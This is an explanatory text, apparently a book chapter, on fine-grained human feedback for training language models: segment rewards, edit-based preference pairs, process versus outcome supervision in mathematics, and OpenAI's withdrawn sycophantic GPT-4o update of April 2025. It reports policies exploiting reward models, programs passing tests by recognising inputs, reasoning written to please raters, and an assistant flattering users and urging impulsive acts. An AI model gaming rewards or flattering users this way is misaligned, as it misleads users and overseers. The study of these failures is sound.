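$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbf{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of reward models, and $L_k$ is the number of segments into which model $k$ divides the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. $R_k(x,y,j)$ is that model's score for segment $j$, and $w_k$ is the weight the designers give it. $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, so each score is given as soon as its segment is finished. The last term is the usual KL penalty, applied to each token, where $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before it. With one reward model and one segment, the formula describes ordinary RLHF.

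### Where the blame lands

PPO trains on surprises rather than on raw rewards. Its extra model, the value function $V$, predicts how much reward is still to come. Leaving out discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, the one-step error is

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

A positive error means that a step went better than expected, and a negative one means that it went worse.

Suppose an answer has four sentences, each treated as one step for simplicity, and the third is false. The sentences receive rewards of +1, +1, −1 and +1, and the value function predicts +1 for each.

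| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 (false) | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after each sentence | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Reward expected from here on | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One-step error | 0 | 0 | **−2** | 0 |
| Single reward at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward expected from here on | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One-step error | 0 | 0 | 0 | **−2** |

The policy receives −1 for the third sentence, and the expected reward for the rest of the response is 1. Before that sentence, the expected remaining reward was 2, so the error is $-1+1-2=-2$. With a single reward, the policy receives the same total of 2 at the end, where the value function had predicted 4. If the value function doesn't detect the mistake when it occurs, the error of −2 is assigned to the last sentence, which was fine.

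PPO also passes part of the penalty for each error back to earlier tokens, because an earlier choice may have led to the mistake. The penalty shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ with each token. If $\lambda$ is 0.95, a token 20 places before the error gets 36% of the penalty, and tokens after the error get none. With a single reward, the penalty starts at the end of the text and passes through the fourth sentence before it reaches the third. Of the values Wu and colleagues tried, 0.95 worked best with segment rewards and 0.99 worked best with a single reward. At 0.99, a token 20 places back gets 82% of the penalty.

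A value function that detected the false sentence would make marks unnecessary. It would lower its prediction from 4 to 2 as soon as the policy had written it, so the −2 would apply to that sentence. But it can learn to do this only from the results of many answers, whereas a mark gives the location directly.

### Toxic sentences

Wu and colleagues first tested segment rewards on toxicity alone. GPT-2 continued sentences from the web that tend to provoke offensive text. Perspective, a classifier trained on millions of human judgments, scored each continuation from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). In the ordinary version, the reward was 1 minus the score of the whole continuation. In the fine-grained version, each sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the score, so a sentence that raised the score from 0.1 to 0.7 received −0.6.

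For any one prompt, the sentence rewards add up to the single reward minus a constant. The two versions therefore give the same ranking of continuations and differ only in when the reward arrives.

The researchers took the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt and averaged the scores. GPT-2 scored 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training on the single reward and 0.081 after training on sentence rewards. The best earlier method in the comparison, which steers the model while it writes, reached 0.136 but produced much less fluent text. Toxicity also fell faster with sentence rewards. However, the researchers didn't have people judge the results, and they used Perspective for both the reward and the final score. The continuations were also at most 48 tokens long, so each had few sentences to score separately.

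### Wrong, irrelevant or incomplete

The question-answering experiment used human raters and questions with more than one reasonable answer, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two men held the office. The researchers trained T5-large, an older and fairly small language model, to imitate 1,000 answers written by people, then had it answer the other 2,853 training questions. They picked 15 raters from about 70 candidates on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The raters highlighted each error, gave its type, pointed to the evidence in the passages and corrected the answer.

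For the baseline, the same raters compared four answers to each question, two at a time, without marking anything. Both jobs took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

The marks produced about 15,400 labelled sub-sentences and 5,000 labelled sentences, and the comparisons about 15,000 pairs. The reward model trained on overall preferences predicted raters' choices only 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The completeness model got 71% of its comparisons right. The models for relevance and facts were right about 70% and 78% of segments. (About two-thirds of the labelled sentences contained no factual error, so a model that never found one would also have scored well on facts.)

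Raters then checked answers to 200 new questions. The policy trained on marks made fewer of both kinds of marked error than the policy trained on preferences. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevant and repeated text. Of the two, the policy trained on marks gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. It also made fewer factual errors and gave more complete answers than a model trained on all the human-written answers, which cost more to collect.

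When raters chose the better answer overall, the result was much closer, at 30.5% to 24.5% with 45% ties. That is 61 questions against 49, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The marks clearly reduced the errors that raters had marked, but the evidence that people liked the answers more is weak. The same raters had also supplied the training labels, so they may have been looking for the same faults.

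### Turning down one weight

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of changing a single weight by training policies with a relevance weight of 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2, while keeping the weights for facts and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3. The policy with the lowest relevance weight produced answers 46% longer on average than the one with the highest. Asked when France joined the American colonists, all three policies began with the same sentences about French supplies and the treaty of 1778. The 0.4 policy stopped after mentioning Spanish and Dutch help. The 0.3 policy added Britain's declaration of war, and the 0.2 policy also named the treaties involved.

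The formula helps to explain the extra length. A true but irrelevant sentence made of two sub-sentences gains 0.5 for being true and loses the relevance weight twice. Ignoring completeness and the KL penalty, its reward is −0.3 at a weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2, so at the lowest weight the model is slightly rewarded for going off topic.

As the designers lowered only the relevance weight, the share of sentences without a factual error rose from 76% to 86% and completeness improved, as measured by the reward models. The researchers think a strong relevance reward makes the policy draw less on the passages, so it answers directly and makes more things up.

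Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual model, when asked how much it cost to raise the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, the policy answered $2 billion. The passage gave that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

### Rewriting the faulty part

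A mark shows where a fault is but not what should replace it. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, 2024) proposed having people or a language model edit a poor answer as little as possible. The edited answer is then paired with the original as the preferred version. Their reward model scores every token and averages the scores. If both versions have the same length and the unchanged words keep the same scores, those words cancel out of the comparison, so when an edit changes two words out of 40, training acts on those two.

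In tests against an older OpenAI model, a policy trained in the usual way won 46.5% of comparisons. Training on edited pairs, still with one score per answer, raised this to 51.2%. Scoring each token as well raised it only to 51.6%, with an uncertainty of 1.8 points. Almost all of the gain came from the edits, although scoring each token halved the time PPO needed, from four hours to two. Claude 2 made all the edits and Claude chose the winners, so the result is evidence about AI feedback rather than human editing.

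*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) splits the work of correcting an answer between people and the model. Raters read two long answers to a difficult question about a document, such as a news article or a research paper. They highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. The model that had written the answer, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time from left to right.

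Each rewrite produces a pair of answers, and the later one should be better. The researchers compared several ways of choosing pairs for training. Four people judged the resulting models on 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4-based judge compared the models' answers to 138 prompts. Both sets of results are Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess.

| Pairs used for training | Rating from people | Rating from the GPT-4-based judge |
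|---|---|---|
| No training on pairs | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two original answers, ranked by a rater | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and its full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version and the next, cut to the same number of pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each version and the next, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

On the usual Elo scale, the last method's 169-point lead over ordinary ranking means it would win about 73% of comparisons. Its 22-point lead over full rewrites means it would win only 53%, and that lead wasn't statistically significant. With equal numbers of pairs, people rated the step-by-step method slightly higher than full rewrites, and the automatic judge rated it slightly lower. The results support rewriting what raters dislike, but give little reason to train on each change separately. A full rewrite would also take less computation,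 since the model could produce it in one go.

When CH-Wang and colleagues trained on step-by-step edits, where the paired answers are nearly identical, DPO sometimes made the model much worse, so they switched to a variant designed for similar answers. A half-finished rewrite may also be worse than the original, for example if its first paragraph is formal and the rest is still chatty, but the method would still teach the model to prefer the rewrite.

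### Segment rewards without marks

Designers who already have thousands of ordinary comparisons may not want to pay for marks. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, learn sentence scores from choices between whole answers. The reward for a sentence is the change in the reward model's score when that sentence is added:

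$$\hat r(c_i)=r(x,c_1,\dots,c_i)-r(x,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}).$$

To train on a rater's choice, the researchers have to combine the sentence rewards into one score for the answer. If every sentence gets the same weight, the intermediate scores cancel, as they did with toxicity, and only an ordinary whole-answer score remains. So they let the reward model learn a different weight for each sentence, which improved its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by 2.7%.

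Single tokens may be too small to judge, since a word like "the" is hardly good or bad by itself. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) score short stretches of text that make sense on their own, with boundaries that depend on the text. They also train on ordinary comparisons and report competitive results on three standard tests.

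Both methods could help PPO identify which part of an answer lowered the reward, but the raters never said which sentence they objected to. If false claims usually appear in long answers, the reward model could learn to penalize length instead of false claims.

### Sketching on a screen

A design can have many small faults at once, and professional designers rarely work by choosing between two screens. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Jason Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 designers at a large technology company to judge app and web screens that a model had generated as code. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four kinds of feedback: choosing the better of two screens, writing comments, drawing boxes on a screen and attaching a comment to each, and changing the design directly in an editing program.

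Direct changes became training pairs immediately, with the designer's version preferred to the original. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the screen's code to follow the advice. When a designer had drawn a box, the system also pointed the model to the code that had produced that part of the screen.

Six of the researchers then chose the better screen in a sample of the pairs without knowing which one the designer's feedback favoured.

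| Feedback | Screens judged | Researchers agreed with the preferred screen |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% |
| Direct changes | 64 | 76.1% |

The researchers agreed with the rankings no more often than expected by chance, partly because an automatic filter had already removed the worst screens, leaving pairs that were hard to judge. A screen and its repaired version should be easier to compare, so the figures don't measure only how carefully designers worked. The clearer difference is still an advantage for training.

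Sketches probably did better than comments because designers used them for specific requests, such as making a piece of text larger. In a general comment, a designer might write that the screen had a poor "information hierarchy", and the language model then had to work out how to fix it.

Jason Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and used each one to train the model that had generated the screens. The sketches gave the best results, followed by the direct changes. Comments and rankings brought no improvement, and rankings gave the worst result despite providing the most data. The reward model trained on 181 sketches also improved two other models, and judges preferred the screens from one of them to those from GPT-5, then a leading commercial model. The judges were the same six researchers. They didn't know which model had made which screen, but they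 compared each pair of models only about 27 times.

If two checkout pages both hide the total price, choosing between them doesn't teach the model to make the price stand out. A designer who enlarges the price adds a better page to the training data that the model might never have produced. Two designers can also fix the page in different ways without contradicting each other, whereas if they disagreed about a ranking, one of them would have to be outvoted.

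Some faults appear only when people use a page. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 24 people carried out tasks on generated websites. They wrote 341 comments, and a model given 355 recordings of their screens listed 585 problems, including moments when participants seemed confused. A coding agent repaired the sites. The system then traced each changed line back to the step in which the original model had last written it, and corrected that step in the training record. This is credit assignment across a long series of actions. For both models tested, training on problems found in the recordings gave the highest ratings, above training on the participants' own comments or on the 2,979 problems listed by an automatic inspection of the code.

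### Time, boundaries and the whole answer

How much longer detailed feedback takes than a simple choice depends on how long the choice itself takes. Designers made almost five rankings a minute but needed nearly three and a half minutes to change a screen. The difference was much smaller for long texts, because raters had to read everything carefully in either case. CH-Wang and colleagues found that ranking two answers took 419 seconds, while ranking and marking them took 455. In the question-answering study, raters took as long to mark one answer as to compare four, so marking took longer per answer but not per question. The people who set up the task also have to decide what counts as an error and how large a segment should be, and those decisions change from task to task.

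Raters rarely highlight exactly the same words. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had two people mark 300 answers and found little agreement on where errors began and ended. But the raters agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant, repeated or incoherent, 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% on whether an answer was complete. Chance agreement would be between about 50% and 63%, judging by how common these errors were in the data. The researchers chose the size of their segments partly because raters agreed more about whole segments than about exact boundaries.

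Agreement on exact passages was negligible in the rewriting study too. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that raters weren't asked to find every fault, so a rater who left a passage unmarked might still have agreed that it was bad. Whether missed faults do any harm depends on how designers use the marks. The question-answering reward models were trained to treat unmarked text as correct, so each missed error became a wrong label. A rewrite uses only the marked faults, so a missed one stays in both the original and the rewrite.

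Adding up segment scores also assumes that an answer is as good as its parts. Medical advice might include an instruction to take a tablet with food in one paragraph and an instruction to take it on an empty stomach in another. Each sentence might be acceptable alone, and two raters could reasonably mark different ones as wrong. Deleting both would remove the contradiction but leave the patient without an instruction. The reward model for facts could detect the contradiction only if it compared the two sentences, and it would still have to assign its score to one of them. An overall preference score like Sparrow's can penalise the contradiction without choosing a sentence.

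## Marking each step of a mathematical solution

A mathematical solution proceeds in steps, so it is easier to divide than an essay, and a computer can usually check its final answer. Feedback on each step is called process supervision, and feedback on the final answer alone is called outcome supervision. Mathematics is useful for comparing the two because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

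*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The team used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. One version of the model wrote many solutions to each problem and trained on those that ended in the right answer. Another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Each version then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and its most common answer counted as its final answer.

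| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| On final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On people's written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two versions got almost the same number of answers right, though the first needed only a few tokens per problem from people instead of hundreds. But the first version's reasoning was worse. One problem asked how many masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, wrote that there are "2 days in a day", and multiplied six by two to get the right answer, 12.

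The figures for faulty reasoning come from raters who checked 200 correctly answered problems for each version, with two raters per solution. For the version trained on final answers, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of solutions and at least one did in 31.7%, so they disagreed about nearly a quarter of the solutions, even though the problems were school arithmetic. The version trained on written solutions did better on both measures, at 4.8% and 18.0%.

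The researchers also had raters mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave them labels for 9,856 steps. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to choose among the 96 solutions written by the imitating version. The share of right answers reached through faulty reasoning fell to 3.5%. A reward model trained only on final answers did nearly as well, at 4.4%. This second model's judgments of individual steps matched the raters' labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it had trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning may lead to a good result more often.

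### 800,000 labelled steps

OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and much more human feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model built on GPT-4 solve competition problems from the MATH dataset, writing one step per line. Raters marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was ambiguous or was reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The neutral label let the researchers decide later how to count ambiguous steps.

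Raters saw the correct final answer but no model solution, since one might have biased them towards a particular method. They stopped at the first step they marked negative. In an early phase they had labelled several alternatives for every step and written their own step when all were bad, but they spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. To qualify for the main phase, a rater had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers kept testing raters throughout the project and removed those whose work declined too much.

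The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers looked for convincing wrong answers, solutions that the current reward model rated highly even though the final answer was wrong, because a reward model learns little from obvious mistakes. The reward model had missed at least one error in each of these solutions, unless the automatic check had misgraded the answer. The main phase had ten rounds, and the researchers retrained the reward model between them. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps were correct.

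In a simulation with smaller models, labels on convincing wrong answers were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions. The studies described earlier found little benefit from choosing uncertain pairs, but those researchers knew only where their reward models were unsure. Here, checking the answers identified solutions that the reward model had definitely misjudged.

The finished reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these chances to score the solution. Suppose it gives four steps 0.99, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.95:

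$$0.99\times0.98\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.37.$$

If the third step is wrong but the answer comes out right by luck, a check of the final answer gives the solution full marks. Multiplying the step scores gives it 0.37, and the third step's low score shows where the error is. A rival solution with four steps at 0.95 would score 0.81 and be chosen instead. Multiplying slightly favours short solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 score 0.82, while thirty such steps score 0.55. Using the lowest step score instead removes this bias but gave almost the same results.

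### Choosing solutions without training the policy

In the main test, the policy, a GPT-4-based model, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the reward model picked one finished solution per problem. The researchers never used the reward model to train the policy.

| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on step labels | 78.2% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
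| Most common answer | 69.6% |

OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), described a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which is easy to misread as reinforcement learning. The experiment showed that step labels can train a better reward model, but it didn't test what happens when a policy is trained against that reward model. By the formula for best-of-$n$ given earlier, choosing from 1,860 solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6.5. Reinforcement learning often produces a larger divergence, which gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model.

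Some exploitation was already visible on the easiest problems. As the number of solutions to choose from grew, the reward model trained on final answers did slightly worse, because more of the wrong solutions received high scores. The one trained on steps did not get worse, but it also accepted some convincing mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one per colour, but missed that Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him when he picks one to return. The reward model trained on steps accepted the resulting answer of 1/6, although the correct probability is 1/3.

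The comparison in the table isn't quite fair, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using their large step-trained reward model in place of raters. They labelled the same solutions in three ways: by the large model's verdict on each step, by whether it accepted every step, and by whether the final answer was right. Step labels worked best and final-answer checks worst at every dataset size. Final-answer checks did worse than the other whole-solution method because they reward right answers reached by bad reasoning. Step labels did better than both because they show where the mistake is. Because the labels came from a model rather than people, the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't measure how much human labels would add.

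The researchers also suggested why DeepMind had found so little difference in answer accuracy. In their results, training on a small number of step labels worked about as well as training on a large number of final-answer labels, and step labels did better only when there were more of them. The advantage also held on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where the model trained on step labels picked a right answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers.

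### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

Despite these results, much later training of reasoning models relied on verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why DeepSeek's researchers chose them. Before R1, they trained a version called R1-Zero without first having it imitate any solutions. They rewarded it for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, without judging the steps.

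For each question, the policy wrote 16 solutions. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compared each solution's reward $r_i$ with those of the other solutions in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every step in a solution gets the same number, even a bad step in a right solution, so it takes many attempts to separate good steps from bad ones. R1-Zero's training used more than 5 million solutions, about 70 times as many as people labelled for PRM800K. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem.

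DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether they judged steps or final answers, because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. Retraining them to keep up would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps early in R1's development. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it stopped partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

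Long solutions make that judgment even harder. R1-Zero learned to recheck its work and try other approaches, so it might later correct an early claim. A rater following OpenAI's procedure would mark the first mistake and stop, even if the model fixed it two lines later. Training on such labels could discourage a policy from exploring and then correcting itself. DeepSeek worried more broadly that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the policy could discover, whereas OpenAI had counted reasoning "endorsed by humans" as a benefit of process supervision.

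An answer check doesn't make reasoning readable, though. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the designers added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people preferred the result.

### Step scores behind an answer check

Researchers have since revived step feedback with methods that need fewer human labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common substitute, in which a model continues a partial solution many times and the latest step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed after the second step but only two of 16 after the third, the score drops from 0.75 to 0.125, and the third step is probably wrong. The score measures whether a step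 tends to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. If the model usually corrects a certain mistake later in the solution, a step with that mistake would still score high. Generating so many continuations also takes a lot of computation, and *P2S* (2026) points out that the amount grows with the length of the reasoning.

Human labels were still useful at the end of 2024. On *PROCESSBENCH*, which tests how well models find errors in mathematical reasoning, existing step reward models did worse than one simply trained on the human-labeled PRM800K dataset.

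Better labels don't remove DeepSeek's main objection to learned judges. *VeriGate* (2026) raises the same objection to using step scores as the main reward, and proposes making their use depend on a verifier. Another method, for programming, adds a reward for good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) goes further by keeping step feedback out of the reward and using it only to decide where the policy should make its next attempts. A mistaken step score can then waste computation, but a high score doesn't directly increase the policy's reward.

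Step rewards can also cause problems even when every label is correct. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that they can make training unstable and reasoning unnecessarily long. For instance, if every correct step earned a point, a policy could earn more points by splitting one calculation into five.

### Human critiques as a process reward

The case for feedback on reasoning is stronger when there are only a few possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a critique of two responses and then choose the better one. Training usually rewards only the choice, but a model that guesses will be right half the time.

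One example compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model wrote that both were factually correct and chose the first for its structure. A person also chose the first, but because the second contained historical errors. The reward model would get full credit for its choice, and its training would not correct it for missing the errors.

The researchers reported that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, though some models did worse. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one smaller model trained to judge. On mathematics problems, however, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found many more such cases in 2022, but they used older models and human judges, while here Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning. The newer result still weakens the case for step labels in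 problems with many possible answers, where guessing rarely works.

To reward sound critiques, Wang and colleagues compared them with critiques written by people. A language model picks out the main points of each and measures their overlap with an F1 score, which falls if the reward model misses a person's point or adds points of its own. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is invalid}\\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the choice is right,}\end{cases}$$

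where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the overlap is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a person made two main points and the reward model made three, with one in common. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and the F1 score is 0.4, so there is no bonus. Had the model made only the shared point, the score would be 0.67 and it would get the bonus. Recall alone would be easy to exploit by listing every possible fault, and the researchers did find that it tended to encourage reward hacking.

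The check was much more accurate when it used the human critique. In a small test of 49 critiques, GPT-5 mini classified 86% correctly when it measured their overlap with a person's main points, but only 49% when it judged them directly. Training with the extra reward produced better critiques and more accurate choices than training on choices alone.

Few datasets contain human critiques, so the researchers trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward where critiques were missing. The reward model's critiques changed during training, so they kept updating MetaRM. The same kind of distribution shift had led Anthropic and Meta to collect new comparisons. The researchers report results comparable to those from using human critiques throughout. People could therefore write critiques for only part of the data, though MetaRM still needs fresh examples to compare with those critiques as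 training continues.

### When the answer isn't enough

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success. A designer can reward a computer chip layout for using little power and space without knowing how to draw one, but would need detailed expertise to judge each design decision. If someone needs only the final number in a calculation, a cheap check of that number is probably a better use of money than marking each step.

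A student who reads the mask solution needs more than the number 12, and so does a user who has to decide whether to trust an answer that nobody can check quickly. In such cases, step labels give direct evidence about the reasoning. They can also reward partial progress on a problem that the policy never solves. They don't guarantee that the written reasoning produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the computation may happen inside the network, so a policy could learn to write steps that raters approve of while reaching its answer in another way.

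It is also uncertain how much step labels help outside mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) raises the question of whether models trained on PRM800K can find errors in medicine or law, where reasoning is less orderly and experts may disagree about what counts as a mistake.

### People behind the answer check

Training with verifiable rewards moves people's work away from judging individual solutions. DeepSeek's designers still had to choose the problems, including 26,000 in mathematics. They left out proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct, so the policy got no direct practice at a major part of mathematics. They also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, which a guess would get right 12.5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues note that other developers often remove such questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply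 the answer.

Someone also has to build the checks. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two contest sites that don't publish their tests, so it had a model write candidate tests. The researchers discarded any test that correct programs failed, then kept those that exposed faults in incorrect programs. A policy can still make a mistake that none of the incorrect programs contained, and its faulty program may then earn full marks.

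People also shaped R1's reasoning, mainly its style. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions to sound like a person thinking aloud, a model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek acknowledged that this style might make users trust the model more than they should. For open-ended requests, where no rule could check the answer, the company used learned reward models. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because it had found that longer training could lead the policy to exploit them.

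To find an exploited check, people have to look at outputs that passed it. A program that passes by recognising the test inputs gets as high a reward as a real solution, and the training curve looks just as good. Once designers notice the trick, they can add a test or penalise it. Uesato and colleagues warn that this works only for exploitation people can detect, and that designers may fix the most obvious cases without removing the cause.

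## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

ChatGPT's users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings cost OpenAI almost nothing, and they come from the person who wanted the answer, while a paid rater often judges a reply meant for someone else. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the assistant had become too eager to please. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means pleasing or agreeing with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

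### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update over 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users complained almost immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More worryingly, the assistant also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI acknowledged on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

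On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the earlier version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

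The restored version dated from late March and was somewhat sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, had made the chatbot annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A rollback replaces the whole model, so it can't remove one behaviour and keep the rest.

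### A new reward beside the old ones

OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT with several rewards at once, based on criteria such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI hasn't published the formula for combining them. The simplest would be a weighted sum, much like Sparrow's.

Training responds to differences in reward between replies. If two rewards favour different replies, the one with the larger weighted difference determines which reply training favours. A reward can therefore lose influence even though its own weight stays the same.

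Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks what the assistant thinks. A candid reply points out that the plan leaves out the rent, and a flattering reply praises the user's courage. The primary reward gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A second reward, which predicts how likely the user is to click thumbs-up, gives the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The primary reward always has a weight of 1.

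| Weight of the thumbs reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | **1.05** | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.30 | **1.40** |

The preferred reply changes when the weight on the new reward passes 0.75. Below that, the new reward only narrows the candid reply's lead, so a designer who checked only which reply scored higher would see no change.

OpenAI gave a similar explanation on 2 May, saying it believed that its primary reward had been limiting sycophancy and that the update's changes had together weakened that reward's influence. Besides the thumbs reward, the update changed how the model used memory (information kept from a user's earlier conversations) and added more recent data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. In the restaurant example, a thumbs reward with a weight of 0.5 cuts the candid reply's lead from 0.30 to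 0.10. If a change to memory alone would cut the original lead by 0.15, the candid reply would stay ahead under either change, but if the two effects add up, the flattering reply would win by 0.05.

This was an early assessment, and the post describes no experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's two posts also differ on how new that reward was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter post published a few days earlier, describes the ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models and attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The later post says the update introduced an additional reward based on the ratings. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI apparently hadn't used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years (Willison,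 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

### What the checks were looking for

OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

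The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly tested whether a malicious user could do harm with the model, though they also included questions about suicide and health. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan isn't malicious, and excessive praise doesn't break rules against dangerous content. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

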